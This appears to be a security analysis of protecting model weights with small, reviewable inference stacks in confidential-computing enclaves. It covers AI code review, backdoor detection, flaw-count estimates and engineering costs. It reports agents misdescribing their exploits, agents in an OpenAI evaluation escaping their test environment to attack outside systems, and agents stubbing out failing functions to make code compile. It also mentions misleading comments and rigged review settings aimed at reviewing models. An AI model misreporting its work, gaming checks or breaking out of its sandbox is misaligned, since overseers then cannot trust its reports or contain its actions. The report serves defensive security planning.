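AI reviewers can also help against backdoors. Agents can compare every release package with its repository and account for every odd file at little cost. That check might have exposed the xz backdoor, but few people want to do it. Some backdoors take the form of ordinary memory errors, so a search for accidental flaws can remove them even if nobody realises they were deliberate.

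The owner can also search the same code again whenever a better model appears, so a backdoor has to evade detection by models that its author could not test against. An AI developer may even have an unreleased model to use as a reviewer, which would give it an advantage over outside contributors to PyTorch or Linux, but a smaller one over an insider who can use the same model.

Owners can also test an AI reviewer far more thoroughly than a human one, by planting hundreds of flaws in copies of the code. If the reviewer finds all of 50 randomly chosen test flaws, the owner can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 6% of similar flaws. That estimate may not apply to a backdoor based on a new idea, which could be unlike any of the test flaws.

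### How many flaws are left

The number of flaws a search finds does not show how many remain. A search that finds 100 flaws leaves about 11 behind if it catches nine in ten, and 900 if it catches one in ten. Nobody knows how many flaws AI systems miss in real software, so Lbath and colleagues score the systems by the share of their reports that are correct.

A first search can miss many flaws that later searches find. In June 2026, OpenAI reported 24 root exploits from a search of more than 30 million lines of Linux. Four months later it had exploits for 948 flaws. The later search probably involved more effort and better methods, but OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes a similar increase at Mozilla, which used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had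 found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

If two searches are independent, their overlap can give an estimate of the total number of flaws. When one search finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if the searches find 60 and 50 flaws, with 30 in common, the estimate is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. Together they have found 80 different flaws, so about 20 should remain.

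The formula assumes that finding a flaw in one search doesn't make it more likely to turn up in the other. Suppose instead that a program has 80 easy flaws and 400 hard ones. Two similar models each find 60 of the easy ones, with 45 in common, and none of the hard ones. The formula estimates 80 flaws in total. The models have found 75 between them, so the owner would expect 5 more when there are really 405, and a well-made backdoor would be among the 400 hard ones.

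The estimate can also be too high, because reading code and running it tend to reveal different bugs, which lowers the overlap. Of the 31 PyTorch bugs that Yang and colleagues found, the fuzz tests they used for comparison had missed 30. That overlap of one produces a huge estimate of how many bugs remain.

Overlap with other people's discoveries has similar limits. A third of the Linux flaws OpenAI found were being publicly discussed, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026). If other people had found all of those independently, it would suggest that everyone else together had found about a third of the flaws of this kind, but it would not show what share OpenAI had found.

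A small overlap between two similar searches is therefore a useful warning, but a large one is only weak reassurance. Optimists can argue that an unchanging program must eventually run out of flaws, but Lbath and colleagues describe the evidence as unsettled. One study found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, after years of audits. OpenAI has since found a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an ordinary user become root.

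If several strong models search a short, stable program and stop finding flaws, an attacker using similar models will probably find none either. This is a good reason to run the program, but it doesn't prove that no flaws remain.

### Attackers, fixes and new code

Attackers have many of the same tools. A researcher writing for APNIC (2026), the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, used commercial Claude models and GLM 5.1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Lbath and colleagues found that open models caught up within months in finding and confirming flaws. OpenAI's Linux exploits cost $1,279 each, while hacking contests pay $20,000 to $70,000 for similar ones, according to OpenNET.

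The owner of an enclave can still search a new version for flaws before attackers do, by withholding approval until the search is finished. Finding and fixing flaws can be quick. OpenAI found five exploitable flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and developers fixed three of them within days of their introduction. An outside attacker may not have a copy of a private runtime to search, though a malicious employee would.

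Fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. By May 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The number of patches was low partly because many reports were still recent. But Lbath and colleagues found that although the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, neither the time from report to fix nor the time from disclosure to attack had changed noticeably. The surge in new attacks that many people feared had therefore not yet appeared in the data.

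Every fix also changes code that reviewers have approved. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved to a two-week cycle for stable updates because AI finds so many bugs, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). An enclave owner who adopted every update would have to check 26 releases a year. If each check took five working days, that would take up 130 of a reviewer's 220 working days.

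Lbath and colleagues cite a study of 4,080 security fixes in which about 7% failed to remove the flaw completely. At that rate, about 66 of the 948 Linux patches would be incomplete. AI now writes many of the fixes. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, says AI fixes account for most of the progress in the latest kernel (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*). A malicious contributor could take advantage of the rush of fixes by reporting a real bug and attaching a fix that contains a hidden bug.

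Code is growing even faster inside AI companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news site Infobae. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If an engineer added 50 lines a day in 2024, which is a guess, they would now add 2,250, and a colleague would need 11 hours to read each day's code.

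An enclave doesn't have to grow at that pace, because its owner can limit changes and refuse new features, even ones that are easy to write. The same tools can also write tests, remove unused code and explain unfamiliar code to a human reviewer. The owner's requests largely determine whether AI increases or reduces the amount of code to review.

### Trusting the reviewer

If an owner approves code because an AI model found nothing wrong, the TCB grows to include the model, its instructions, the software that runs it and the people who can change those instructions or that software. A malicious engineer could remove one folder from the list of files to search, and the final report would still show no problems. The engineer might then not need to fool a human reader. Code under review may also contain comments written to mislead the model.

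Agents sometimes describe their own work incorrectly. According to Markovic, agents in an early Linux run claimed 200 successful root exploits, but people found that 20 had used a different flaw from the one assigned. Those exploits still worked, so the mistake did little harm in a search for flaws. In a test of whether a patch had fixed a particular flaw, the same mistake could lead an owner to approve a bad patch or reject a good one. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added a separate check.

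A second model helps only if it catches flaws the first one misses. If each misses 10% of flaws and their mistakes are independent, 1% of flaws will get past both. If the second also misses half of what the first misses, 5% will. Shared blind spots are a particular worry when the same model writes and reviews the code, since it may miss the same mistake both times. Models from different companies may still learn from much of the same public code. The PyTorch results suggest that varying the method also helps, for example by combining AI reading with fuzzing.

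Reviewing agents can also endanger the systems around them. OpenNET reports that during the Linux project, one agent found a flaw in QEMU, the program that isolated the test machines, and another wrote an exploit for it. Lbath and colleagues describe a more serious incident in July 2026, in which agents under evaluation at OpenAI used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment and attacked several outside systems, including the AI company Hugging Face's. An agent capable enough to audit an enclave should therefore work on a copy with dummy weights, on a network with no route to the real weights or the key service.

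An owner can reduce the trust placed in AI reviewers by letting them block a release but leaving approval to people. A faulty model could still cause delays or miss a flaw. The rule is useful for GIFT's monitor, because people can read the code themselves and use the AI's findings as a further check. It helps less with PyTorch, Linux and the GPU driver, where people's approval will rest mostly on the AI's report.

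## What a smaller stack costs to build and maintain

For people to be able to read all the software that handles the weights, the developer has to write much of it from scratch, make it fast and keep it up to date. Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network of servers, has written its own inference engine, and it was slightly faster than vLLM on a single GPU. A small engine can therefore be fast when it is new. The work that is harder to avoid comes later, when the developer has to support new models and new GPUs and fix security flaws.

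### What confidential computing costs by itself

The GPU's confidential mode slows inference whatever software the developer chooses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measured the slowdown in June 2026 on a server with eight B200s by running each test with the mode on and off. Throughput fell by about 1% to 3% when inference was well configured, and by 30% to 40% with unmodified serving frameworks.

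Much of that gap comes from how often the CPU sends work to the GPU. Confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each of these launches. In one test, vLLM made about 185 launches each time it generated the next token for its batch, so each step took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. A CUDA graph, which bundles many launches into one command, removes most of this delay. Frameworks also stall while each new token travels back to the CPU, but a software patch lets them keep working during the transfer. With both changes, the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%.

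Older hardware did worse in another test. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) measured losses of 15% and 17% for two models at fixed request rates. They advise planning for 15% to 25% spare capacity. They did not trace the cause of the losses, so the software may account for part of the difference from the B200 results.

None of this is a reason to avoid a smaller stack. A purpose-built engine might lose less than vLLM, because its programmers can put a whole step into one graph, while vLLM splits it at every attention layer.

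### Cloudflare's engine

*How we built the most efficient inference engine for Cloudflare's network* (Krasnov and Galicer) describes Infire, an inference engine Cloudflare introduced in 2025. Cloudflare had been using vLLM but would not run a third-party Python program beside its other services without a sandbox. The sandbox used extra processing power and made vLLM slower to start. Cloudflare also wanted to run several models on one GPU and to tune the code for its own hardware.

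Infire has a web server, a batcher and an engine, all written in Rust. On an H100 with 200 requests running at once, it handled 40.9 requests per second, compared with 38.4 for vLLM and 37.1 for sandboxed vLLM. Infire used a quarter of one CPU core, while sandboxed vLLM used two and a half cores.

The first version of Infire served only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and could not spread a model over several GPUs or use compressed weights. Cloudflare kept vLLM for several other models. By April 2026, Infire supported three ways of dividing a model among GPUs, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post. Krasnov and Galicer don't say how many people built Infire or how long its code is, so Infire is better evidence about speed than about staffing.

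Infire would also need changes before it could run in an enclave. It compiles its GPU kernels when it loads a model, so the compiler would have to be inside the trusted boundary, and the boot measurements would not directly cover the compiled kernels. The developer could instead compile the kernels in advance. Infire still calls one of NVIDIA's closed libraries for some large matrix multiplications.

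Cloudflare runs Infire without the sandbox because it trusts its own code more than third-party code. A developer worried about insiders can't assume its own code is more trustworthy, so it would need to pay for reviewers as well as programmers.

### The speed that simple engines give up

How much speed a small engine loses depends mostly on which features its programmers leave out. Batching is the most important one to keep. A GPU spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, and batching lets it use each fetch for many users at once. In the Blackwell benchmark, eight GPUs without confidential mode produced 173 tokens per second for a single user and 6,042 for 128 users. Each of the 128 users got only 47 tokens per second, but an engine that served one person at a time would produce 97% less in total.

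Red Hat (2025) saw a similar pattern when it compared vLLM with llama.cpp, a lightweight C++ engine, on H200 GPUs. vLLM's throughput rose with the number of users, while llama.cpp's stayed flat and new requests had to queue. Red Hat considers llama.cpp better suited to single users and to work that can wait. Infire includes batching, which helps explain why it can keep up with vLLM.

Freezing the software also means forgoing updates that can make the same GPU faster. In one large example, the patch for confidential mode cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, which is 54% more throughput. An owner who froze the enclave just before that patch would need about three GPUs to match two patched ones.

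Few updates help everyone that much. The main performance work in vLLM's *Release v0.28.0*, from 2026, was for one model, Kimi-K3, and would do little for an enclave that serves a different model. An owner can also copy a single improvement into a frozen version and have reviewers check only that change.

Some of the speed of mainstream frameworks is hard to get in confidential mode. Cloudflare gains efficiency by reading prompts on one machine and generating answers on another, according to InfoQ (2026). This works best when GPUs in different machines exchange data directly over the network, which confidential mode blocks on current hardware. A small engine that can't split work this way therefore loses less performance inside an enclave than outside one.

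### Reviewing every upstream change

Shi and colleagues report that SGLang, another open-source serving framework, had about 5,000 commits in the year when vLLM had 7,500. The table uses the earlier guess of 50 changed lines per commit and the earlier review rate of 200 lines an hour for 880 hours a year per reviewer.

| | vLLM | SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per working day | 34 | 23 |
| Hours of reading per working day | 8.5 | 5.7 |
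| Full-time reviewers, one reader per change | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Full-time reviewers at Lucent's slower inspection rate | 9.4 | 6.3 |

A large AI developer could easily afford these reviewers. But the figures leave out PyTorch, the GPU driver and everything else in the enclave, and the reviewers would be reading code by people they know nothing about. Release v0.28.0 alone contained 584 commits from 270 contributors, 76 of whom were new to the project.

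A developer with a purpose-built engine can ignore most of this work. If one vLLM commit in ten contained an idea or a fix worth copying, that would be 750 a year, or three or four per working day. Somebody would still have to look through all the commits to find them, but missing one would leave the engine somewhat slower or delay a fix, and would not let unreviewed code into the enclave.

### New models, new GPUs and missing diagnostic tools

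When a new model uses a different design, vLLM's many contributors share the work of supporting it, while the owner of a private engine has to do it alone. An AI developer has some advantage because it designs its own models and can tell the engine's programmers months in advance what will change. It can also ask researchers to avoid features that would complicate the engine, but they may refuse if those features make the model better.

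GPUs also change, and engineers must redo low-level tuning for each new generation. Cloudflare, for example, wrote some of Infire's GPU kernels in low-level code for NVIDIA's Hopper chips. If an engine runs only on old GPUs, its owner must either keep buying them or leave new ones idle until the port is ready and reviewers have approved it.

A simple design can also be slow when GPUs have to communicate. The Blackwell benchmark compared two ways of dividing a model among GPUs. In the first, the GPUs share each layer's calculations and constantly combine their results over encrypted links. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, confidential mode reduced this setup's throughput by 14.5%. The reduction was 1.9% for a different model, which was divided so that the GPUs exchanged less data. An engine that supported only the first method would have less code but might need more GPUs for long prompts.

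Confidential mode also hides information that engineers rely on. NVIDIA turns off detailed profiling of GPU kernels and restricts fine-grained timers, since both could leak secrets. Tuning software that depends on those timers can then select slow kernels. Engineers can do most profiling and tuning on an ordinary server with dummy weights, but a problem that appears only in confidential mode will take longer to find. If they use vLLM, another user may already have found the same problem.

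### Security fixes for a private fork

A private fork is a copy of a project that its owner changes separately. Trimming vLLM into a private fork takes less work than writing a new engine, but the owner has to check whether each flaw found in vLLM also affects the fork. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) reports a flaw in versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x that lets anyone who can reach the server use up its memory through the code for one model, Nemotron-VL. An owner who had deleted that model's code could ignore the warning, but one who had kept it would have to upgrade across many versions at once or copy the fix into older code, where it might not work properly. The incomplete vLLM fix that depended on the PyTorch version shows how easily that can happen.

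AI has made flaws easier to find, so there are more fixes to track. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that the Valkey project, which forked the Redis database in March 2024, published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. It also released almost three dozen related fixes in those eight months. A handful of maintainers have to reproduce each reported flaw, judge how serious it is, write the fix and release it for every supported version.

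Valkey receives bug reports from outsiders. In one two-week period, three researchers independently reported the same bug. But the owner of a secret runtime has to pay for every search. One search of a 100,000-line runtime would cost $43,000 at the 43 cents per line that OpenAI spent on its Linux search, excluding the cost of having people check the results. Monthly searches would cost about half a million dollars a year.

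Installing every update immediately is also dangerous, because a release can contain malware. In October 2026, attackers slipped malware that steals passwords and keys into a release of LiteLLM, a program that routes requests to AI models (Markovic, 2026, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*). It was the project's second such attack that year. Waiting for review reduces this risk but leaves an enclave exposed for longer to the flaws that a genuine release fixes.

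### What AI does to the price

*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting working software, which programmers warned against for decades. It lists five companies that rewrote large programs or announced plans to do so. Two of these rewrites are especially well documented.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used about 50 automated workflows to translate its 535,496 lines of Zig code into Rust in 11 days (Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and for each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked its code for faults. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

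GitHub moved the software behind its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), this took about 14.5 weeks and 128 sets of changes, and GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) is somewhat sceptical of headlines that credited the work to one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that GitHub could not have afforded such a rewrite before AI agents.

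Reading the code would take far longer than writing it. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 4.4 years to read Bun's roughly 780,000 lines of Rust. GitHub's changes averaged at least 6,250 lines each, or 31 hours of reading, so keeping pace would have taken about 14 full-time reviewers.

Sumner read a lot of the new code beside the original, but not all of it. He also checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences, and he relied on a test suite with more than a million checks. That was a reasonable way to test whether the new Bun behaved like the old one. The tests worked for both versions because Bun's developers had written them in a third language, TypeScript.

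A developer can test a new inference engine in a similar way, by running the same weights and prompts through it and vLLM and checking that the results agree to within rounding error. But an engine with a backdoor that returns the weights in response to a secret request could pass every time, because the test only checks whether the answers to those prompts are right.

The port is also known to have broken 19 things that worked before. One of these failures came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig's version ran a function and checked the result in every build, but the Rust compiler removed the whole line from release builds. A security check written this way could pass in testing and be missing from the production enclave. Agents told to make the code compile also replaced some of the failing functions with empty stubs. Sumner corrected this by changing the agents'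 instructions, but the stubs resemble the empty validation function that Selmanaj found in Apple's code.

Neither company was trying to make its program smaller, and Bun's code grew. Shrinking a serving stack means deciding which features to drop, and AI can reduce the work of carrying out those decisions. A developer could have agents write a separate short engine for each model, so that no engine contains code needed only for other models. Agents could also port GPU kernels to a new chip or rewrite a confusing module until a reviewer finds it clear.

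The limit is how much code people can read. Six reviewers who read every line twice can cover 528,000 lines a year. At the peak of the Bun project, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, a rate that would produce more than those reviewers could read in a year in under seven hours. An owner who wants the code to stay readable therefore has to cap how much of it the agents may change, and accept that some useful improvements will be delayed.

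### A fleet compared with a team

Suppose 20 people write, review and maintain the smaller stack. Each costs $600,000 a year, and they spend another $3 million on AI and test machines, for a total of $15 million a year. If the engine loses 5% of its throughput, the developer needs 1.053 times as many GPUs (1/0.95) to serve the same requests. A 30% loss requires 1.43 times as many (1/0.7). The table assumes that the fleet's cost rises in proportion to the number of GPUs.

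| Yearly cost of the fleet | Extra GPUs after a 5% loss | Extra GPUs after a 30% loss | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $0.5 million | $4.3 million | $15 million |
| $100 million | $5.3 million | $43 million | $15 million |
| $1 billion | $53 million | $429 million | $15 million |

The team costs more than the GPUs in the smallest fleet, so the engine's speed hardly matters there. In the largest fleet, the team costs only 1.5% as much as the fleet, and cutting the engine's speed loss from 30% to 5% would save $376 million a year, enough to pay for 25 such teams. The owner of a large fleet should therefore spend heavily on making the small engine fast, though every optimisation gives reviewers more code to read.

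These numbers don't include the cost of delay. If review delays a new model by a month, a public service may lose customers to a competitor, and the lost revenue could easily exceed the cost of the team. The developer may also be unable to buy extra GPUs at any price, and then a 30% loss means serving 30% fewer requests.

### Which deployments can bear the cost

A restricted deployment avoids many of these costs. Suppose a developer keeps its most capable model for 200 of its own researchers, on a fleet that costs $10 million a year. The engine has to support only one model and one type of GPU, and it can leave out image input, customer billing and most of the options that a public service offers. The developer can freeze the engine for six months. If the engine runs 30% slower, the researchers wait longer or the company spends another $4.3 million. The total is about $19 million a year on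 top of the original fleet, which is probably small compared with the cost of training the model.

A public service has less freedom. Its customers expect new models and features quickly, use it in ways the engine's programmers didn't foresee, and can leave if it is slow. It can still afford to build and maintain a small engine for a popular model that stays in use for a long time, but it would struggle to do so for dozens of models that change every few weeks.

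Internal use can also be large. If thousands of AI agents do research with the model around the clock, they may need as many GPUs as a public service, and a 30% loss would slow the company's research. Such a developer needs the speed of a public engine but can still do without most of its features.

The small stack also protects the weights only while no other stack runs them. If the developer later releases the same model to the public on vLLM, a thief can wait for the release and attack that larger stack. The $15 million a year then buys protection only until the release, which may be worth the money if a rival would gain most from stealing the model before then.
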